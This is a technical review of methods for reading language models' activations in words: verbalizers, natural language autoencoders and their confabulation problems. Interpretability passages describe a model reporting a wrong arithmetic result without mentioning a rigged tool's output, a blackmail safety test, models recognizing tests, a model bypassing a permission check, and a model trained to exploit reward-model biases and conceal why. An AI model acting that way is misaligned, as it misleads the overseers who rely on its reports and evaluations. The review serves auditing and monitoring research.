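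An inverter built from the smaller model Qwen3 4B scored 0.39 on activations from Llama 3.1 8B before this stage and 0.62 after four rounds of it, compared with 0.49 for the best question-answering verbalizer. But the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats also rose, from 1.5% to 37%. Qwen3 32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's grading biases. Zhao and colleagues used a different grader for texts unlike the training data, and there too AVPO's outputs contained invented patients' names far less often than those of the question-answering verbalizers.

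AVPO prevents the question from influencing what the inverter writes and makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't solve the problem that Li and colleagues raised. Its training rewards the inverter for recovering the source text, which a researcher normally already has, so even a perfect inverter would do no better than the text-only baseline.

### One verbalizer for many models

Another approach is to have one model read other models' activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read activations from Llama, it got between 0% and 20% of each kind of fact right, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama read its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a system that closes most of this gap. A small adapter network converts an activation into a series of "soft tokens", lists of numbers in the format that the verbalizer (the model reading the activation) uses for words.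 The adapter first learns to help the verbalizer reconstruct the source text while the verbalizer's weights stay fixed. Then both are trained together on 950,000 questions and answers about the source texts.

With this system, Qwen3 4B answered factual questions about Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did, scoring 0.40 to Llama's 0.42 on a measure of how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones. A researcher can also reuse a trained verbalizer for a new target model by training only a new adapter, which reduces the compute needed to study large models.

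The adapter was essential for getting the facts about a particular text right, so the verbalizer was not just guessing from the question. But these questions, like AVPO's, have answers in the source text, so *Universal Activation Verbalizer* calls its output a readout of recoverable information rather than a causal explanation. Li and colleagues suggested a stricter test that would suit such a system. A researcher could choose inputs to which the verbalizer and the target model respond differently, then check whether giving the verbalizer the target's activations moves its answer toward the target's response.

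### Do the answers help predict behavior?

People often consult a verbalizer because they want to know why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* tests whether the answers help with that. Adam Karvonen, who led the work on Activation Oracles, also led this study. Its data comes from CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and investigates it in four steps:

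1. Run the target model 30 times on each prompt.
2. Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behavior.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in various ways and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses. The function `randomNum(max, min)` returned numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. The input names had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed them `a` and `b` and left the calculation unchanged.

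Each experiment provides a question with a known answer. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. It did this for 1,294 edits, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. Each score is the chance that an edit that changed the behavior got a higher estimate than one that did not.

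| Information available to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and a verbalizer trained by reconstruction | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, with Qwen3 8B as the target, and with more or fewer tool calls. The predictor didn't ignore the tools, since the oracle changed the predictor's answer for about one edit in ten, usually to "no effect". This change was wrong when the edit mattered and right when it didn't, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

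One of the losses shows how a plausible description can mislead. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The verbalizer trained by reconstruction produced text about famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the predictor lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but changing it did stop Gemma from looking up "xqc".

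The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but both were already visible in the transcript. The predictor lacked information about how they were linked. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, the reconstruction-trained verbalizer explicitly stated the cause for only three.

Oracles did well on secret words partly because training a model to hide the word "moon" makes "moon" show up in its activations where nothing in the prompt accounts for it. An oracle can succeed by reporting whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out.

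The test has limits. Most of the behaviors were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. The tools could also read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. In its reports on new models, Anthropic uses such tools for harder questions, such as whether a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The summary of *Would this change your answer?* points out that this finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it not seen the bypass as legitimate. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

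## Natural language autoencoders and explanations trained by reconstruction

Question-answering verbalizers learn from answers that researchers take from the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used a training signal that doesn't require such answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it, and here the compressed form is ordinary text. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

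### From an activation to text and back

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies activations from a single layer, often about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text about an activation. The activation replaces one token in that prompt. The reconstructor runs only up to the layer the activation came from. It receives only the verbalizer's text and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

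If $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $V$ the verbalizer, $z$ a text it writes and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{h}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

This loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A description is therefore scored only by how closely the activation can be rebuilt from it, whereas the losses for e-SNLI and for question-answering verbalizers use text written by a person or another model.

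The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means that the text was no more use than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

In an invented example, activations have only two numbers. Half of them are (1, 0), from verse about rabbits, and half are (0, 1), from tax forms. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from it to either activation is 0.5. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of (1, 0):

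| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse about a rabbit | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 | +1.00 |
| Verse about an animal | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 | +0.33 |
| A children's rhyme | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | +0.33 |
| A piece of English text | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1.67 |

The average error is 0.25. If the verbalizer does equally well on tax forms, the FVE is 1 − 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If all its descriptions were as useful as "verse about a rabbit", the FVE would be 0.8. The description "a piece of English text" is true, but it fits both activations, so the reconstructor can only guess their average.

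The reconstructor learns from these errors by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights so that each description leads to numbers closer to (1, 0). Regression doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the words it picks, and "animal" can't change into "rabbit" by small steps. The verbalizer therefore uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Its reward for a description is minus the squared error, $r = -\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$.

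For open models, the researchers used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards. In its standard form, the advantage of description $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. The update makes descriptions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the example, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15, which gives the numbers in the last column. Both models update at every step, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed judge.

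### Starting from another model's summaries

This training fails if the verbalizer starts as an unmodified copy of the target. The copy has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense, and the reconstructor has nothing to learn from. Even when training makes progress, the text may be unreadable, because the loss does not measure whether a person can understand $z$. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

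Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both models on summaries first. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the last token before the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary.

Opus was prompted to give the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next word, rather than an ordinary summary, and to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, broke off mid-name at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name had to continue as "Joseon Dynasty", that the passage was in the style of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow.

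After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the study, with slower gains as training went on. During that stage, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start. Penalties of this kind usually subtract from the reward an amount proportional to

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid h)}{p_0(z\mid h)}$$

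where $p$ is the probability that the current verbalizer writes $z$, and $p_0$ is the probability that the starting version would have written it. The starting version would almost never write a string of garbled characters, so such a string costs a lot even if the reconstructor can use it. The finished NLAs still write in Opus's style of short paragraphs with topic headings.

The summaries may also have introduced a bias. Opus was given the passage but not the activation, so the verbalizer was first trained on Opus's predictions of what another model would be processing. If those predictions wrongly treat genre as something models always track, for example, the verbalizer will start out reporting genres, and the penalty will make this harder to train away. Training for reconstruction discourages claims that make reconstruction worse, but not claims that have no effect on it.

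Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt leads Opus toward a certain kind of answer, which introduces unknown biases that they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they mostly used ordinary text (about 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs) instead of conversations, where Opus might have speculated about an assistant's motives. But they then used the NLAs mainly on conversations, often to find out about motives.

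Training made the descriptions more informative. The researchers tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in five settings where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain, and scores rose with the FVE for all three. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Opus 4.6. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the tests can show that an NLA is improving but not that it finds anything a reader of the text would miss. The FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of the five tests.

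### Changing a planned rhyme by editing the text

The reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so a researcher can edit a description and see whether the target model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study Haiku 3.5. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ends the second with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku was already representing "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the second line. The Opus 4.6 NLA's description of the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

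The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout this description, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$, gave the direction of the change. They then changed the target's activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

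The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activation. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, Opus never ended the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The choice of layer may partly explain this. The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they could use an NLA for the layer where the earlier study had found the planning.

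The result shows that the description is connected to something that affects the output, but not necessarily to a plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made "mouse" more likely to appear anywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the code and pushed the activation in the resulting direction. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a push in a random direction.

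That edit did not insert the new answer, so it is better evidence that the text had captured something Opus computed before choosing the number. However, Opus's behavior in this setting depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public version of Opus.

### Replies in Russian and a misreported sum

Anthropic's staff also used NLAs to investigate real faults in Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, Opus replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka probably wasn't the trigger, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

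The researchers looked at five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. This made it unlikely that the verbalizer was just mentioning languages indiscriminately. The model seemed to infer from very little evidence that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English and left the responses untranslated. They searched the data and found examples of this.

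Finding the faulty examples strongly supports the hypothesis, because they exist whether or not NLAs are reliable. Proving that they caused the behavior would require a comparison with a model trained without them. Still, the descriptions gave the researchers an idea they might not have had otherwise. With a question-answering verbalizer, someone would first have had to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the question could have prompted a yes.

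In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the NLA's descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, the method used to show how Haiku added 36 and 59. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Opus was still processing the problem. Both that earlier result and the tool's 492 influenced Opus as it wrote its answer, but the earlier result had more influence. The graph is a largely independent check because it uses sparse autoencoder features rather than text from a verbalizer.

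The NLA's descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from but has no bearing on the references to deception, so that part of the account depends on the verbalizer's wording.

Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it works. *Would this change your answer?* tested a verbalizer of this kind on hundreds of ordinary behaviors and found that the verbalizer's text rarely named the cause of a behavior. NLAs may be more useful to an investigator who can follow up an odd remark with experiments than to a reader who wants an answer from the text alone.

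### Suspicion of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so testers want to know when this happens. They can check the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but a model may represent its situation as a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test. The NLA's text for that run included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

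To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. A language model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Its judgments agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The team applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities.

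Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the explanations described Opus as suspecting a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had at least one such description, and on seven of those 10 Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Such descriptions also appeared in two of 50 (4%) of Anthropic's own coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

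The comparison with ordinary use matters because one stray remark among 50 descriptions is enough to flag a response. If a share $p$ of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of flagged responses would be

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

A mistake in one description out of 1,000 would then flag 4.9% of responses. The figure stayed below 1% in ordinary conversations, so mistakes there must be rarer than about one in 5,000 descriptions. Random errors at that rate could not account for 16% or 26%.

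However, the errors might not be random. In one description that counted as a sign of suspicion, the verbalizer wrote that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus and may recognize that format itself, so it could name the benchmark even if the target model had only represented a bug report laid out in a certain way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this risk is smaller than if they asked Opus about the whole conversation afterward, because the verbalizer gets only one activation and has less to draw inferences from. They describe this as speculation.

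They also checked whether the measure responds to changes that should make a model more or less likely to suspect a test. On all six evaluations they tried, pushing Opus's activations toward a direction associated with being tested raised the figure, and pushing them away lowered it, even on some where Opus never wrote about tests. This confirms that the verbalizer can detect such a direction when researchers put it there. In another check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analyzed a compound in the lab. The figure fell or stayed the same every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A verbalizer that only recognized exam formats would also have produced this result.

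The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Opus wrote about being tested, partly because a random sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand seldom includes the relevant ones. But even tokens right beside the written remark had descriptions that didn't mention a test. The researchers advise using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a result of 20% does not mean that Opus suspected a test 20% of the time.

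### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The researchers also tried NLAs on a model trained to hide the reason for some of its behavior. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score another model's responses during training. The invented study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

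An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the cause of the odd behavior. It succeeded if it found that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, and agents without one in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe and then found that the NLA's text described this as a known bias of reward models.

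The agents still failed about six times out of seven, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. For instance, they showed a feature for chocolate in recipes without linking it to reward models. The scoring may have slightly favored NLAs, because the researchers had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the fake study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. It also did not help them find many more of the 47 behaviors.

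The NLA's training data did not include the fake documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, which had been trained on them. The verbalizer's explanations could therefore have come from information already stored in its weights instead of from the activation, as happened with the verbalizers trained on facts about invented people. This might not matter to an auditor, since the verbalizer and Haiku contain the same hidden information, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what Haiku was representing when it added the chocolate.

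One result suggests that the activation did contribute. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular biases. If the verbalizer had drawn only on its memory, the layer should have made little difference.

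### Layers, cost and what words may leave out

An NLA describes one layer at one token, so an investigator who picks the wrong layer can miss what they are looking for, as the audit of Haiku shows. It also doesn't describe how information moves from one layer to the next or how the model combines it. For the misreported sum, the researchers needed an attribution graph to see that the earlier answer had influenced the model more than the tool's answer had. Because the verbalizer is also an opaque model, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

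The method also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Developers may not have to repeat this for every version of a model, since an NLA for one version seems to work on others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully, however.

Running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. The researchers consider that roughly the practical limit, and the conversations they audit are often longer, so they have to choose which parts to read. A sparse autoencoder or a simple classifier needs only a small calculation per activation and could run all the time.

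Some of what an activation contains may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 fails to recover 30% of the variation in the activations, and we can't tell from the FVE whether the missing part is noise, detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens, or something that no text could express. The researchers report that this had not hindered their audits so far, but an audit that missed something for this reason would look the same as an audit of a model with nothing to find.

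Anthropic's need for tools that read activations has nevertheless grown. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward safety work aimed at results in 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's chain of thought may reveal less in future. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. NLAs may be too expensive for some of that work, since Anthropic had described them in May as impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training.

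## Why a good reconstruction does not make the explanation true

An NLA's training score depends on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the verbalizer's text, so text can score well and still be wrong. In the rabbit couplet, for example, the NLA's descriptions referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations.

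Anyone who has the prompt can catch that mistake. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" is much harder to check, because it is about the model's processing and the prompt isn't enough to verify it. Almost all measurements of NLA accuracy therefore cover only claims about the input.

### How often claims about the input are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and checked them against the passage. Many were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about people, places and other named things, and 24% of those about details. Most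 of the false claims were close to correct. For the Korean passage, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust a repeated theme more than a single detail. This is a sensible rule, although a verbalizer with a systematic error could repeat the same wrong guess across tokens.

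They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The differences also suggest that training should gradually remove false claims, but it didn't.

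In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judged whether the source text supported each claim in the NLAs' descriptions. To test usefulness separately, they showed the judge only the description, asked it about features of the source text such as topic, sentiment or tense, and had it pick the text's real continuation from ten options.

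| Target model | Claims the source did not support | Correct answers about the source | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

A description can be mostly wrong and still useful because a wrong detail often conveys the right theme. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are invented, but a reader can still tell that the passage reveals somebody's real name.

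A claim that the source doesn't support can still be faithful to the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to answer an English message in Russian, nothing in the message supported the NLA's references to Russian, but they were probably right about what Opus represented. Lek and colleagues measured agreement with the source, which is only a proxy for agreement with the activation. It's a reasonable proxy for most details, since Qwen is unlikely to have represented Jonn Hart as Tracy Ellzell.

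Lek and colleagues then used Anthropic's method to train their own NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. As the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose, so did an index combining unsupported claims with faults in the writing. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more errors. But the result is less favorable than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, where the rate stayed level. The two teams used different models and judges, and either could explain the difference in results.

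The same training that added unsupported claims to the descriptions also added specific information. To test this, the researchers paired similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge a question with opposite answers, such as who lent the book. As training progressed, the judge increasingly favored the right answer when it had the matching description rather than the other one.

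### Starting from false descriptions

Before reinforcement learning, an NLA learns from Claude's guesses about what a model would be processing. Zhang and Turner changed those guesses to find out how much the guesses affect the finished NLA. They used Qwen2.5 7B and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did.

In one experiment, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to end every description with it, but the sentence disappeared completely after about 12% of the reinforcement learning. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, with metaphors about its merchant networks. These references took longer to disappear, but after 200 of the 780 training steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

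Training can remove a sentence that is the same for every activation, because it takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. But false text that varies with the activation may remain, because the reconstructor can use it.

Zhang and Turner tested this by telling Claude to write guesses related to each passage but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then trained one NLA on false guesses and another on normal ones, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the results.

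| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Accurate claims before reinforcement learning | Accurate claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, even though one made ten times as many accurate claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61, but a much larger share of its claims were accurate.

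Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction quality. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA they trained on only the final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

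The other possible reason is that false claims can carry information if they follow a pattern. If the verbalizer regularly describes Latin American crafts as Portuguese, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese" as a sign of Latin America. The experiments don't show how much each reason contributes. In either case, training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to correct the false claims.

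### Information that the reconstruction score ignores

Lek and colleagues also proved that the reconstruction score can ignore true and informative statements. Many different activations can lead to the same description, so the reconstructor has to make one guess that suits all of them. Let $H$ be an activation drawn at random from those that fit a description, $\mu$ the average of those activations, and $u$ the reconstructor's guess. Anthropic's method scales activations and guesses to length 1, so the squared error is

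$$\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = \lVert H\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2-2\,H\cdot u = 2-2\,H\cdot u$$

On average, this equals $2 - 2\,\mu\cdot u$. The best guess points in the same direction as $\mu$, which makes $\mu\cdot u$ equal to the length of $\mu$. The lowest possible average error is therefore

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

The best possible reconstruction score depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. If a statement rules out some of those activations but leaves the average unchanged, it cannot improve that score.

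Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). These average to (0, 0), so the lowest error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" leaves right and left, which also average to (0, 0), so the lowest error is still 2. The description "right or up" leaves two activations that average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, so the lowest error falls to about 0.59. Both descriptions are true of (1, 0) and rule out two of the four activations, but only "right or up" lowers the error.

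Lek and colleagues designed a variant called Flow-NLA to reward both. Its reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what the noise was. The noisy copy is

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ set the mixture. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), and the noisy copy, divided by $a$, is (0.55, 0.5). With moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.6 on this scale), right and up are almost equally likely. The best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the error falls to about 0.01.

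The noise level matters. With hardly any noise, the reconstructor doesn't need the description, and with almost nothing but noise, it can again do no better than the average. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over many levels. The reward for a description $z$ is

$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" earns about $\log 2$ more than a description with no information. That is the amount of information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

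The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the same three models:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Flow-NLA | Correct answers about the source, standard | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than the standard method and was about as useful. Its writing also had a third to a half fewer faults. Most of its claims were still unsupported. Its main advantage is that the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its starting level, while the standard method's share rose by up to 11 percentage points.

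The proof shows that the standard score misses some true information, but it doesn't show why training adds false claims, so it doesn't explain this improvement. Flow-NLA's score also rewards any text that helps predict the activation, including false text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they ran the models differently, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

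### Recognizing the right activation

A description could identify an activation correctly but still be of little use for deciding between two similar accounts of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested these abilities separately on a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The NLA's own reconstructor turned two candidate descriptions into activations, and the test selected the description whose activation was closer to the real one. This setup favors the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, and because a human reader would not have the real activation to compare with.

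The identification test compared each conversation's own description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The conversation's own description won all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations. The discrimination test compared the description with copies in which another language model had made one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons across 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73% includes the 50% expected from guessing.

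The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this model had no support in the source. If the original claim was already false, the judge had to choose between two false claims. Suppose a share $s$ of the original claims were true, and the judge always preferred a true claim to a false one but guessed between two false ones. It would pick the original in a share

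$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

of comparisons. With $s$ at 20%, that is 60%, so even a judge that never missed a true claim could have produced this result.

Another of Denamganaï's measurements avoids this difficulty. It shows how much a change to the description increases the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, which was about 22° to begin with:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the angle |
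|---|---|
| A word or two changed, so that one claim becomes false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

Rewording the description without changing its meaning damaged the reconstruction far more than changing one claim did. The reconstruction barely depended on the original claim, whether or not that claim was true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found much the same on a larger sample. The test changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check where a topic was known to be in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

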